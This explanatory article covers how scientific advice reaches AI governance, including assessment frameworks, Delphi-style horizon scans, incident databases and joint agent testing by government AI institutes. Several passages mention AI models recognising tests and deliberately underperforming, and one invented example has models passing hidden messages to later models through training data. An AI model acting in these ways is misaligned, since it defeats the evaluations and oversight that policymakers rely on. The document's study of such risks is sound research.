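# Science-policy interfaces and horizon scanning for AI: how scientific advice reaches international governance

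## What a science-policy interface does, and why AI is a hard case

A science-policy interface is a standing arrangement through which scientists gather and judge research findings, pass them to policymakers, and receive questions from them. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. A chief science adviser's office and a parliament's evidence unit are smaller examples. *Glossary of Terms* (Allen and Hernández-Mondragón, 2026), a reference list from the International Network for Governmental Science Advice, defines the term more loosely, as the social processes and relationships through which scientists and policy actors exchange and interpret knowledge. The international bodies on AI are at the formal end of that range, with a mandate, a membership and reports to deliver.

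Much of the work of such bodies is scientific assessment, in which experts judge what existing research shows, how certain the findings are and where they conflict. Assessors mostly review other people's studies. Horizon scanning, which starts earlier, is a structured search for emerging issues whose importance few people have recognised yet. It relies on weak signals, which are early and ambiguous evidence that a change may be coming.

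Science-policy interfaces and horizon scanning both differ from forecasting, although they may draw on it. A forecaster assigns a probability to a question that somebody has already posed, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date, while a horizon scanner looks for questions that nobody has posed. Regulators make and enforce binding rules, whereas governments are generally free to ignore an advisory body. Lobbyists want a particular decision, which puts them on the advocacy side of the distinction Allen and Hernández-Mondragón make between explaining and advocating, since an advocate explicitly supports or discourages particular options. Many international panels must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they may describe options and their consequences but may not recommend one.

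### From a signal to a new question

Some AI models appear able to detect when researchers are testing them, and such a model might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. When a researcher finds a remark in a model's written reasoning that the situation looks like a test, that remark is a weak signal. Assessment begins when experts collect the relevant studies and ask how often this happens, in which models, and whether it changes the test results. The draft assessment then goes to review, where outside scientists may check it and, in some bodies, governments must also approve the summary sentence by sentence.

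The next step is to deliver the findings to governments. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026) listed this problem among the obstacles to measuring AI in a report published days before governments met in Geneva that July. Governments may use such a finding or ignore it. If they use it, they will probably come back with a question, such as whether regulators can still learn anything from a passed safety test, which starts another round of research.

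### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Whether anyone uses the advice depends heavily on how its audience judges it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), the standard account, argues that advice works better when it has credibility, relevance and legitimacy at once. Credibility means that the audience finds the information scientifically sound. Relevance, which the paper calls "salience", means that the information bears on a decision the audience faces. Legitimacy means that the audience thinks the process was fair and took account of different interests and values.

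An earlier working paper by the same group, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), introduces these one at a time through a simple example. When one scientist advises one official, the only problem is relevance, since the scientist may well answer a question the official does not have unless the two talk. If a second scientist gives contrary advice, the official must also judge which of them is credible. Legitimacy becomes a problem when there is a second official, perhaps from another country, because both officials will want to know who framed the problem and whose concerns the scientists heard. A global panel faces all three problems at once.

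The group claims that advice must meet a minimum standard on each quality with several audiences at once. A surplus of one quality does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had little interest in the questions its assessors asked, and largely ignored it. The IPCC was weak on legitimacy in its early years because participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their regions.

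These are judgements, so they vary with who is judging. Most officials cannot check the science, so they rely on proxies such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Cash and colleagues describe a state geological survey's assessment of an underground water reserve. State officials trust it because good geologists wrote it and peers reviewed it, while local landowners distrust it because the geologists do not know the conditions on their land.

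Improving one quality can weaken another. If a panel lets governments review its draft before publication, they will find it harder to dismiss the report as somebody else's science, so its legitimacy rises. But a reader who learns that diplomats altered the wording may wonder whether the changes reflect evidence or political interests, so its credibility falls. Excluding governments also has a drawback, since nobody is then present to say which questions need answers. Government review is meant to address a real suspicion. In the opening pages of *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), William Clark describes studies of the UN's ozone diplomacy which suggested that participants presumed scientific information to carry the political interests of the country that produced it.

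Some measures help on all three counts. For example, including scientists from developing countries in an assessment that richer countries dominate can add missing knowledge, lead to better questions and widen the sense of ownership.

The evidence for this framework is qualitative. Cash and colleagues compared cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. In southwest Nebraska, a water district and a county farm adviser brought farmers, federal hydrologists and university researchers together to model the local aquifer, and the farmers could ask what a cap on pumping would do. Several districts in Texas were ready to regulate pumping but had weak ties to the scientists, so they lacked models that might have persuaded their constituents. The contrast fits the framework, but other differences between the two places could also explain it. Cash and colleagues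 also said they had found no formula for balancing the three qualities.

Critics have complained that the scheme looks at advice from the scientists' side. Allen and Hernández-Mondragón describe an alternative list based on what policymakers need: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Cash and colleagues count bad timing as a failure of relevance, but the alternative list makes timing a separate criterion, which seems right for a technology that changes within months.

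### The one-way model and its critics

Before scientists can report a finding, somebody must decide which question to study, which harms to count and how much proof is enough. Much advisory practice rests on a simpler picture that leaves out these decisions, in which scientists establish the facts at a distance from politics, peer reviewers check them, and officials receive a report and act on it. This picture is appealing because distance protects research from officials who would prefer a different answer.

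Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics at Harvard, is the best-known proponent of a different view, called co-production, in which knowledge and social order take shape together. This view does not require believing that facts are invented. The essay collection *States of Knowledge* (2004) develops the idea across institutions, identities and public debate. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, use it to criticize talk of a "post-truth" age, which they think assumes a past in which facts stood apart from political norms.

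The EU's AI Act contains a rule that was shaped by science and now shapes some of the research. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Research supports the choice of measure, since models that use more computation in training tend to be more capable, but it did not supply the cut-off. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for international rules and found starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Once a law contains such a number, companies have a reason to count operations, and researchers have a reason to study how well the count tracks danger.

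The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles for experts, which a review in American Scientist sets out. The pure scientist publishes and leaves the rest to others. The science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. The issue advocate argues for one course of action, and the honest broker lays out the available options. Adler (2007), in *Devaluing Science*, quotes Pielke's definition of the broker's task as an effort "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" for whoever must decide. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke adds a figure he distrusts, the stealth issue advocate, who hides a political preference behind a façade of science. A researcher who wants AI training to stop and says only that "the evidence requires it" fits the description, as does one who dislikes regulation and says only that the evidence is insufficient.

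Honest brokering, which is close to what the rule of policy relevance without prescription requires of a panel, has critics. Whoever writes the list of options influences the choice, and the reviewer in American Scientist thought "guided democracy" was a fair name for the view of politics behind the role. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, asks whether open advocacy deserves more credit than Pielke gives it. Pielke concedes that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

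David Guston focuses on organisations rather than individuals. He and his colleagues describe a boundary organisation as one that sits between science and politics and is accountable to each separately. Scientists and officials both take part, often with professional mediators, and the organisation helps them produce things that both can use for their own ends. One of Guston's examples is a patent, which gives a scientist priority and gives a politician a measure of what research funding has produced. The organisation's stability depends on keeping both sides content, which is difficult. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was respected as politically neutral, but a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline.

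Guston's workshop examined whether the idea was plausible, but did not formally test whether such organisations improve policy. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* later questioned how well the concept carries over to global policymaking. AI adds a further difficulty because it involves at least one more side besides science and policy, the private companies that build the leading systems and employ many of the people who understand them. The nearest precedent may be one of the workshop's cases, the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry funded jointly to support and review research on air pollution.

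### Four features that make AI hard

AI changes faster than assessors can report on it. The UN Panel reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would be able to complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long from one annual report to the next. Every advisory body must trade precision against timeliness, but for AI the trade-off is severe. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act on limited evidence or wait until action may come too late.

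A few companies hold much of the evidence. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the same report, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. This strains both credibility and legitimacy, because outsiders cannot check the results or influence what companies test.

Measurement is weak even where access is good. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, and the answers may have been in its training data. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that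 can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A failed test is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, a possibility that the UN Panel takes seriously.

Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, and how soon; some think the outcome could be human extinction. They also disagree about the burden of proof, and could do so even if they accepted all the same test results. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, want developers to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. This disagreement is a practical problem for an advisory body because an honest assessment has to report it, and Cash and colleagues observe that opponents of an assessment's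 implications will use uncertainty and disagreement to attack its credibility.

Governments have nonetheless set up several bodies and meetings to bring evidence on AI into policy:

- From 2023: AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, in the UK, the US, Japan and elsewhere.
- 2024: the EU's AI Act, which provides for a scientific panel that can formally warn the European Commission of risks from general-purpose models.
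- January 2025: the first full International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit.
- August 2025: the UN Panel, which the General Assembly created by resolution 79/325.
- July 2026: the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva; the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027, in New York, for the second.

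## How horizon scanning identifies issues before the evidence is settled

Horizon scanning took one of its central ideas, responding to weak signals, from corporate planning. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) noted that most of the firms surprised by the 1970s oil crisis already had planning systems. Such systems work best with solid information, but by the time information is solid, there may be little time left to act on it. Ansoff therefore proposed responding while the signal is still weak. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) later compared periodic planning with two systems for responding to signals as they arrive, one for strong signals and one for weak ones.

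A weak signal looks much like noise. Most odd observations probably come to nothing, so a manager who dismisses all of them will usually be right. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, write that many organisations scan for weak signals but most then dismiss them as anomalies. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, looked at the filters that stop such signals from reaching a company's decision-makers. A scan therefore needs a procedure for choosing among signals as well as one for collecting them.

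Horizon scanning is also in some tension with evidence-based policy, because scanners deliberately look for issues that lack a definitive body of evidence. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, attribute this point to a critic named Schultz. The tension is smaller if a scan is used to justify research or monitoring, which requires less evidence than justifying regulation.

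Wintle and colleagues distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signs that a known issue is emerging. In the earlier example of AI models that recognise when they are being tested, an exploratory scan might find the first suspicious remark in a model's reasoning. An issue-centred scan would search other models for similar remarks.

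### The Delphi-style scan

The best-documented procedure comes from conservation. William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, and a changing group of colleagues have scanned for emerging threats and opportunities every year since 2009. They use a modified form of the Delphi technique, a forecasting method in which experts judge privately, learn what the others think and then judge again. Wintle and colleagues call a scan "Delphi-style" when participants score the issues more than once and both submissions and scores are anonymous.

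Organisers first have to settle the scope, including the field, the time horizon and the intended users, which can take trial and error. The US Forest Service began one project with the topic "natural resources and the environment", found in a pilot that this was too broad, and narrowed it to "forests".

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe a recent round in enough detail to follow:

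1. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers submitted two to five issues, drawing on their own research and on conversations with an estimated 700 people. This produced 96 issues. The organisers removed six that were out of scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.
2. Participants privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000 on its novelty and its potential impact on biodiversity over the next five to ten years. They received the list in one of three different orders, to counteract scoring fatigue. The organisers then converted the scores to ranks.
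3. The organisers cut the list to 35. They set aside issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, although anyone could argue for keeping one.
4. Each participant looked into four or five of the remaining issues, none of them their own.
5. The group met in September 2025, discussed the issues one at a time, and privately scored each issue again at the end of its discussion.
6. The 15 issues with the best median ranks became the published list.

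Several of these rules counter known habits of groups. Anonymity lets people criticise an idea without knowing whose it is. Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, describe an earlier round in which the person who had suggested an issue could not be among the first three to discuss it. Organisers usually assign an issue to non-specialists, on the theory that they will have fewer preconceptions and that the specialists will speak up anyway.

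Participants are asked whether they have heard of an issue because, in the experience of Wintle and colleagues, people asked for novel issues drift towards well-known ones that they consider important. Excluding well-known issues makes a horizon scan a poor guide to what matters most today. The 2026 scan, for example, took place amid what its organisers called record global cuts in funding for science, conservation and development aid, yet none of its 15 issues concerned the cuts, because they were already happening and well known.

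Researchers have since used variants of the method for bioengineering, the illegal wildlife trade and Antarctic science. The Antarctic exercise looked for research questions instead of threats. Scientists submitted about 1,000 questions online, and 75 representatives debated and voted at a workshop to cut them to 80. A follow-up project worked out which technologies and logistics the research would need, how long they would take to develop and what they would cost.

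The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) applies a similar cycle to numerical estimates. Experts research a question, make a private first estimate, discuss why their estimates differ, and then revise them privately. A facilitator combines the revised estimates mathematically, so the experts do not have to reach a consensus. The protocol suits questions with a definite answer, such as how many countries will report a certain disease by December, but horizon scans rarely start with such questions.

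Wintle and colleagues report that the Delphi method has improved forecasts and group judgements compared with traditional meetings. This is a reason to prefer private, repeated scoring to an ordinary committee, but it is only indirect evidence about horizon scans. Researchers can check an estimate against what happened, but there is no correct novelty score to compare with an expert's 700 out of 1000. Their chapter also mentions an older criticism of Delphi, that it confuses opinion with systematic prediction.

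### How the scoring rule changes the list

The rule for combining scores can decide which issues go forward. In an invented example, five experts score three AI issues from 1 to 1000, and only two issues can go forward. The first is AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) hiring people online to do physical tasks. The second is AI-written comments overwhelming public consultations. The third is AI models passing hidden messages to later models through training data. The numbers in brackets are each expert's ranks, with 1 the highest.

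| Issue (invented) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Median rank | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hiring people | 600 (1) | 550 (2) | 500 (1) | 500 (1) | 200 (2) | 1 | 470 |
| Swamped consultations | 500 (2) | 600 (1) | 450 (2) | 450 (2) | 100 (3) | 2 | 420 |
| Hidden messages | 400 (3) | 450 (3) | 400 (3) | 350 (3) | 1000 (1) | 3 | 520 |

Four experts rank hidden messages last, and the fifth gives it the maximum score. The organiser sorts the five ranks for each issue and takes the middle one, the median. For hidden messages the ranks are 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so the median is 3 and the issue drops out. Averaging the ranks gives the same result, because hidden messages has a mean of 2.6 and the other two issues have means of 1.4 and 2.0.

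Averaging the raw scores reverses the result. Hidden messages comes first with a mean of 520, and swamped consultations drops out. The outcome also depends on how high the fifth expert scores their favourite issue. If that expert had given hidden messages 450 instead of 1000, its mean would have fallen to 410 and it would have lost its place, even though it would still have been the expert's favourite by a wide margin. Ranks remove this effect because they count strong and mild preferences the same.

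The conservation scans have used all three rules. The 2010 list came from mean scores on a ten-point scale, the 2014 list from mean ranks and the 2026 list from median ranks. The later rules limit the effect of one person's extreme scores, but they also make it harder for a lone expert to get an issue onto the list. This is a drawback in horizon scanning because the only person who has noticed an issue may be right about it.

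Two other parts of the procedure partly make up for this. One is discussion, in which the fifth expert can explain the high score before everyone scores again. The other is the reprieve, which lets participants bring back issues that missed the initial cut. In the first global scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010), participants brought back six. A lone expert can use a reprieve to get an issue discussed, but still has to persuade others to get it onto the final list.

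Organisers can also report how much the experts disagreed. Wintle and colleagues suggest Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0, for no agreement, to 1, when everyone ranks the issues identically. For *m* experts and *n* issues without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each issue's total of ranks and the average total. In the invented example the totals are 7, 10 and 13, so S is 18 and W is 0.36. Without the fifth expert, W rises to 0.81. A reader who saw both numbers would know that the panel was fairly united apart from one dissenter, which the final list on its own would conceal.

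### What automated scanning finds and misses

Software can search far more material than 26 people can. Wintle and colleagues describe programs that process large numbers of papers and patents to anticipate which developments will matter most. Some look for signs that an idea is taking hold, such as excited language or a growing use of acronyms and abbreviations, which suggests that researchers have begun to treat it as established. Others look for areas of disagreement in the literature. Some signs appear later than others. Specialists have probably known about a development for a while by the time it has an acronym, though it may still be new to a government.

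The most concrete success in their account comes from news monitoring. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System gathers news reports, blogs, social media posts and research on animal, plant and marine diseases, and registered users promote important items and demote junk. It picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. Australia then began requiring all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. Cases like this, where a signal can be traced to a change in policy, are rare in this literature.

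Machine learning helped to filter the items, but users still had to judge them, and someone had to recognise why a sale of second-hand equipment mattered. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, complains that automated scanning has often become a stand-alone exercise that supplies information without making sense of it.

Wintle and colleagues list three limits on online searches. They find only material that is already online, and reports may lag behind events. Much useful material is behind paywalls, on internal networks, or kept secret for commercial or political reasons. Most search methods also depend on choosing the right keywords, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what to look for.

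The keyword problem has probably eased, because current language models can search by meaning and group documents that describe the same thing in different words. The chapter first appeared in 2020, and its remark that computers may never outperform humans at understanding natural language now looks dated. Better language understanding doesn't address the other two limits. The second is serious for AI, because a search of papers and patents covers only what the companies chose to publish.

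Language models have also started to supply candidate issues. While preparing the 2026 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues realised that participants had used generative AI to write two of the submissions. They scrutinised both more closely, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases are too few to show much about the quality of such submissions.

### The ten-year review

Organisers have rarely checked how their scans turned out. The main exception is *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which reviews the first global conservation scan. In 2009 the scan's participants proposed 61 issues and published 15. Nearly a decade later, the reviewers briefly described what had happened to each of the 15, counted mentions in scientific papers and the news before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style process to score how much each issue's importance had changed.

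"Ten Years On: A Review of the First Global Conservation Horizon Scan" rates five of the scan's 15 issues as having become widely important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. It rates six as moderately important, one as having had little effect and three as not having emerged.

A survey of 12 conservation organisations suggests that the scan was ahead of much of its audience. In 2010, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. With so few organisations, one answer changes each figure by about eight percentage points. By 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had increased. The share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for six.

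The scan mostly brought specialists' knowledge to people who had not yet connected it with their own work. The 2010 entry on microplastics cited a 2004 paper in *Science*, and other entries drew on published research and press reports. A scan can therefore be ahead of conservation organisations without being ahead of science. Passing on existing knowledge in this way is useful, and easier than discovering a threat nobody has written about.

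The results warrant some caution because eight of the review's nine authors had also co-written the original scan, so they were largely assessing their own work. Article counts are a more independent measure, but they measure attention, which can grow faster than harm. The review also covers only one year's list of 15 issues, so a different outcome for one or two would noticeably change the proportions.

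In each annual scan, the conservation group now reviews its list from ten years earlier. The 2026 edition discusses six issues from 2016, including artificial superintelligence, which it describes as having developed rapidly. Because it covers only some of the 2016 issues, it cannot show what share of the full list proved important.

### Why false alarms and misses are hard to count

When an issue on a horizon scan's list never becomes a problem, the scanners may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. The 2016 scan drew attention to the risk of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bars such fishing for at least 16 years. The listing could be counted as a false alarm, because the problem did not occur, or as a useful warning, but neither label would show whether the scan contributed to the agreement.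 Sutherland and colleagues say they cannot determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

In some cases the influence is easier to trace. According to the 2014 scan, an earlier scan helped alert US officials working on food safety rules that sterile farming could affect natural ecosystems. Sutherland and colleagues argue there that scanning may be most valuable when it prompts people to prevent a plausible threat. If so, the best scans would appear to raise many false alarms, because the threats they identified would have been prevented.

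The same group thinks an unlikely issue belongs on the list if its effects could be substantial. Most such issues should not materialise if the scanners have judged them correctly, so listing one that never does is not necessarily a mistake. To assess the scanners' judgement, an evaluator would need to know the probability they had in mind, which a combined score for novelty and impact does not include.

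The length of the list also affects the count. The conservation scan publishes 15 issues every year, however eventful the year, so the fifteenth may be a much weaker candidate in some years than in others. A short list is practical, since Wintle and colleagues think a busy policymaker may be able to absorb only 15 to 20 half-page summaries. But a fixed number makes the share of false alarms hard to use as a measure of the scanners' skill.

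Missed issues are even harder to assess, because there is no complete list of what a scan should have found. Wintle and colleagues say that research on missed issues is still needed. The ten-year figures show how often a listed issue grew, but not how many important issues the scan left out. An evaluator could list the major conservation problems of the past decade and check them against the 2009 issues, but would have to decide which problems counted as major and whether anyone could have foreseen them.

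Biofuels show how hard the second judgement is to make. The 2010 scan cites them as a failure of foresight that predates the annual series, since many people, including some conservationists, had at first stressed the environmental benefits. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that scanners could have identified the issue when the technology was developed decades earlier, when commercial production began, or when campaigners took up the cause. A warning when the technology was first developed might have been too early for anyone to use.

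Some scans anticipate an issue only in part. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* looks back at a 2020 scan that identified, before the Covid-19 pandemic, the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. The scanners had not considered how such a pandemic might affect conservation itself. Whether this counts as a success depends on how broadly one defines the issue, and almost any scan can seem prescient if the definition is broad enough.

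One partial test would be to follow the rejected proposals, which would show how well the group chose among the ideas it had collected. The participants in 2009 left 46 of their 61 proposals off the published list. If those grew in importance about as often as the 15 selected issues, the scoring and discussion added little to the initial collection, but if they grew much less often, the selection helped. This test would not reveal issues that nobody proposed.

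Money is another obstacle, because someone has to keep monitoring the issues after the scan ends. Hines, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), who built a pilot system for tracking issues that scanners had identified, report that clients have historically been reluctant to invest time and money in this monitoring.

### How the choice of participants shapes the list

Sutherland and colleagues acknowledged in the first global scan that a different team might not have identified exactly the same issues. Judging by their addresses, 16 of the 23 authors were based in the UK and the other seven in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. None gave an address in Africa, Asia or Latin America, although much of the list concerned the whole world and one issue was foreign purchases of farmland in developing countries.

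Participants can widen the search by consulting others. At least 369 people contributed ideas to the 2014 scan, and an estimated 700 contributed to the 2026 scan. The organisers say that more than 10% of those 700 came from countries outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, which adds some breadth but is a modest share for a global exercise. The core group also does the scoring, so ideas from outside the group must appeal to its members to survive.

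How much this matters is uncertain. *Ten Years On* found little evidence that participants' expertise was related to the topics identified over ten years of scans. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that marine biologists do not simply fill the list with marine issues. It also fits the procedure, in which participants gather ideas from colleagues and investigate subjects outside their own. But the finding compares only people in the group, so it cannot show what people outside it would have proposed.

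The organisers of the South African scan think their group's composition probably influenced which issues it identified. They suggest that future rounds include people from agriculture and industry, as well as holders of indigenous and local knowledge. Wintle and colleagues recommend a group whose members think differently from one another, and treat demographic diversity as a good proxy for this. They also suggest open calls for issues, advertised beyond the organisers' circles. They warn, however, that language barriers can keep people out and that scholars tend to be over-represented when researchers run the scan.

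## Where early signals about AI come from

Horizon scanners in conservation can ask several hundred colleagues what they have noticed in the field. Scanning for AI issues is harder because much of what matters happens inside companies or in private conversations with chatbots. People who do it rely on news reports of harm, tests by government institutes, developers' published documents, and the judgement of forecasters and foresight groups.

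### Incident databases

Two of the best-known public databases of AI harm rely largely on news reports. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group those about the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates similar work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents, in which AI led to harm, and 5,312 hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

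The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor selects and classifies events from the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event appears under the most common label among them. About 1,000 AI events enter this process each day. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards it identifies daily, around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

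The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, so the monitor is likely to record a later article as a separate event. This probably explains part of the tenfold difference in size between the two databases.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. Language models rate each report by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares such ratings with those of two human experts on ten incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.56 on the risk level each incident would have under the EU's AI Act, while four of the eight models did worse than chance on that question. Clearer instructions brought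 one model up to the human level, but the tracker's team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them.

The UN Panel lists the OECD and MIT as maintaining independent databases. These databases are independent of AI developers, but Mengesha and colleagues think the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database draw largely on the same news sources. Agreement between those two is therefore weak evidence that a trend is real.

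### How incidents go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to reach a public database:

1. Detection: harm occurs in a form that somebody could notice.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
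6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound across the six stages. If 80% of incidents passed each stage, the database would hold about a quarter of all incidents, and if half did, it would hold fewer than 2%. Nobody knows the real percentages, which must differ greatly between kinds of harm. If a chatbot in the United States produces something shocking that goes viral and draws a public statement from its maker, the incident will probably pass all six stages. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the system may be gone before anyone describes the pattern.

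Incident databases have a large regional bias. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), three countries accounted for 60% of the incidents in the AIAAIC database, and the AI Incident Database mostly covered systems from American companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that relying on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. The study also had no accounts directly from children, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Coverage may also decline as AI becomes routine and its failures stop being news, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats as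 plausible.

These gaps make trends hard to interpret. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of increased media coverage. The recorded count is roughly the amount of use times the harm per use times the share of harm reported, so an increase in any of the three could produce a 50% rise. The OECD monitor's developers found that incident counts were rising while their share of all AI news events stayed stable. This is consistent with more news coverage of AI overall, although it doesn't rule out growing harm.

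A count of AI incidents can evidently change far more when a company decides to publish a figure than when the harm itself changes. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. For 2025 it had 12, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the estimate must come from the remaining three, which were composite reports. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

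Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately, and not classifying a trend when the estimates are too uncertain. Without such estimates, the databases are much better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at showing how fast it is growing.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can look for a dangerous ability in an AI system before it harms anyone. The main international group of these institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

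The network has published three joint tests. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B on questions in mathematics, reading and 14 languages. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but went ahead because it wanted to learn how institutes could test together. An exercise in early 2025 examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leaders of that exercise.

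The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The highest rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, while earlier tests of conversation found rates as high as 99%. The institutes caution that the models and topics also differed between the exercises, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards developed for conversation may protect less well when a model can act.

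The marking was unreliable too. The institutes used two language models as judges, which disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being more lenient. In the cybersecurity strand, agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate what they could do.

The institutes said that their main purpose in the agent exercise was to learn how to test agents, and they did not name the models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the network's full report, includes a separate analysis for each of the eight languages other than English. This work is useful groundwork for an early-warning system, but a government cannot use it to decide whether to worry about a particular new model.

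*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined how work was divided in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating answers to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no document shows it running a model. Nor does any document show Canada running one, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. It is unclear from the documents whether either country chose its role. Automated judging of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice errors in those languages had the least control over the automated judges.

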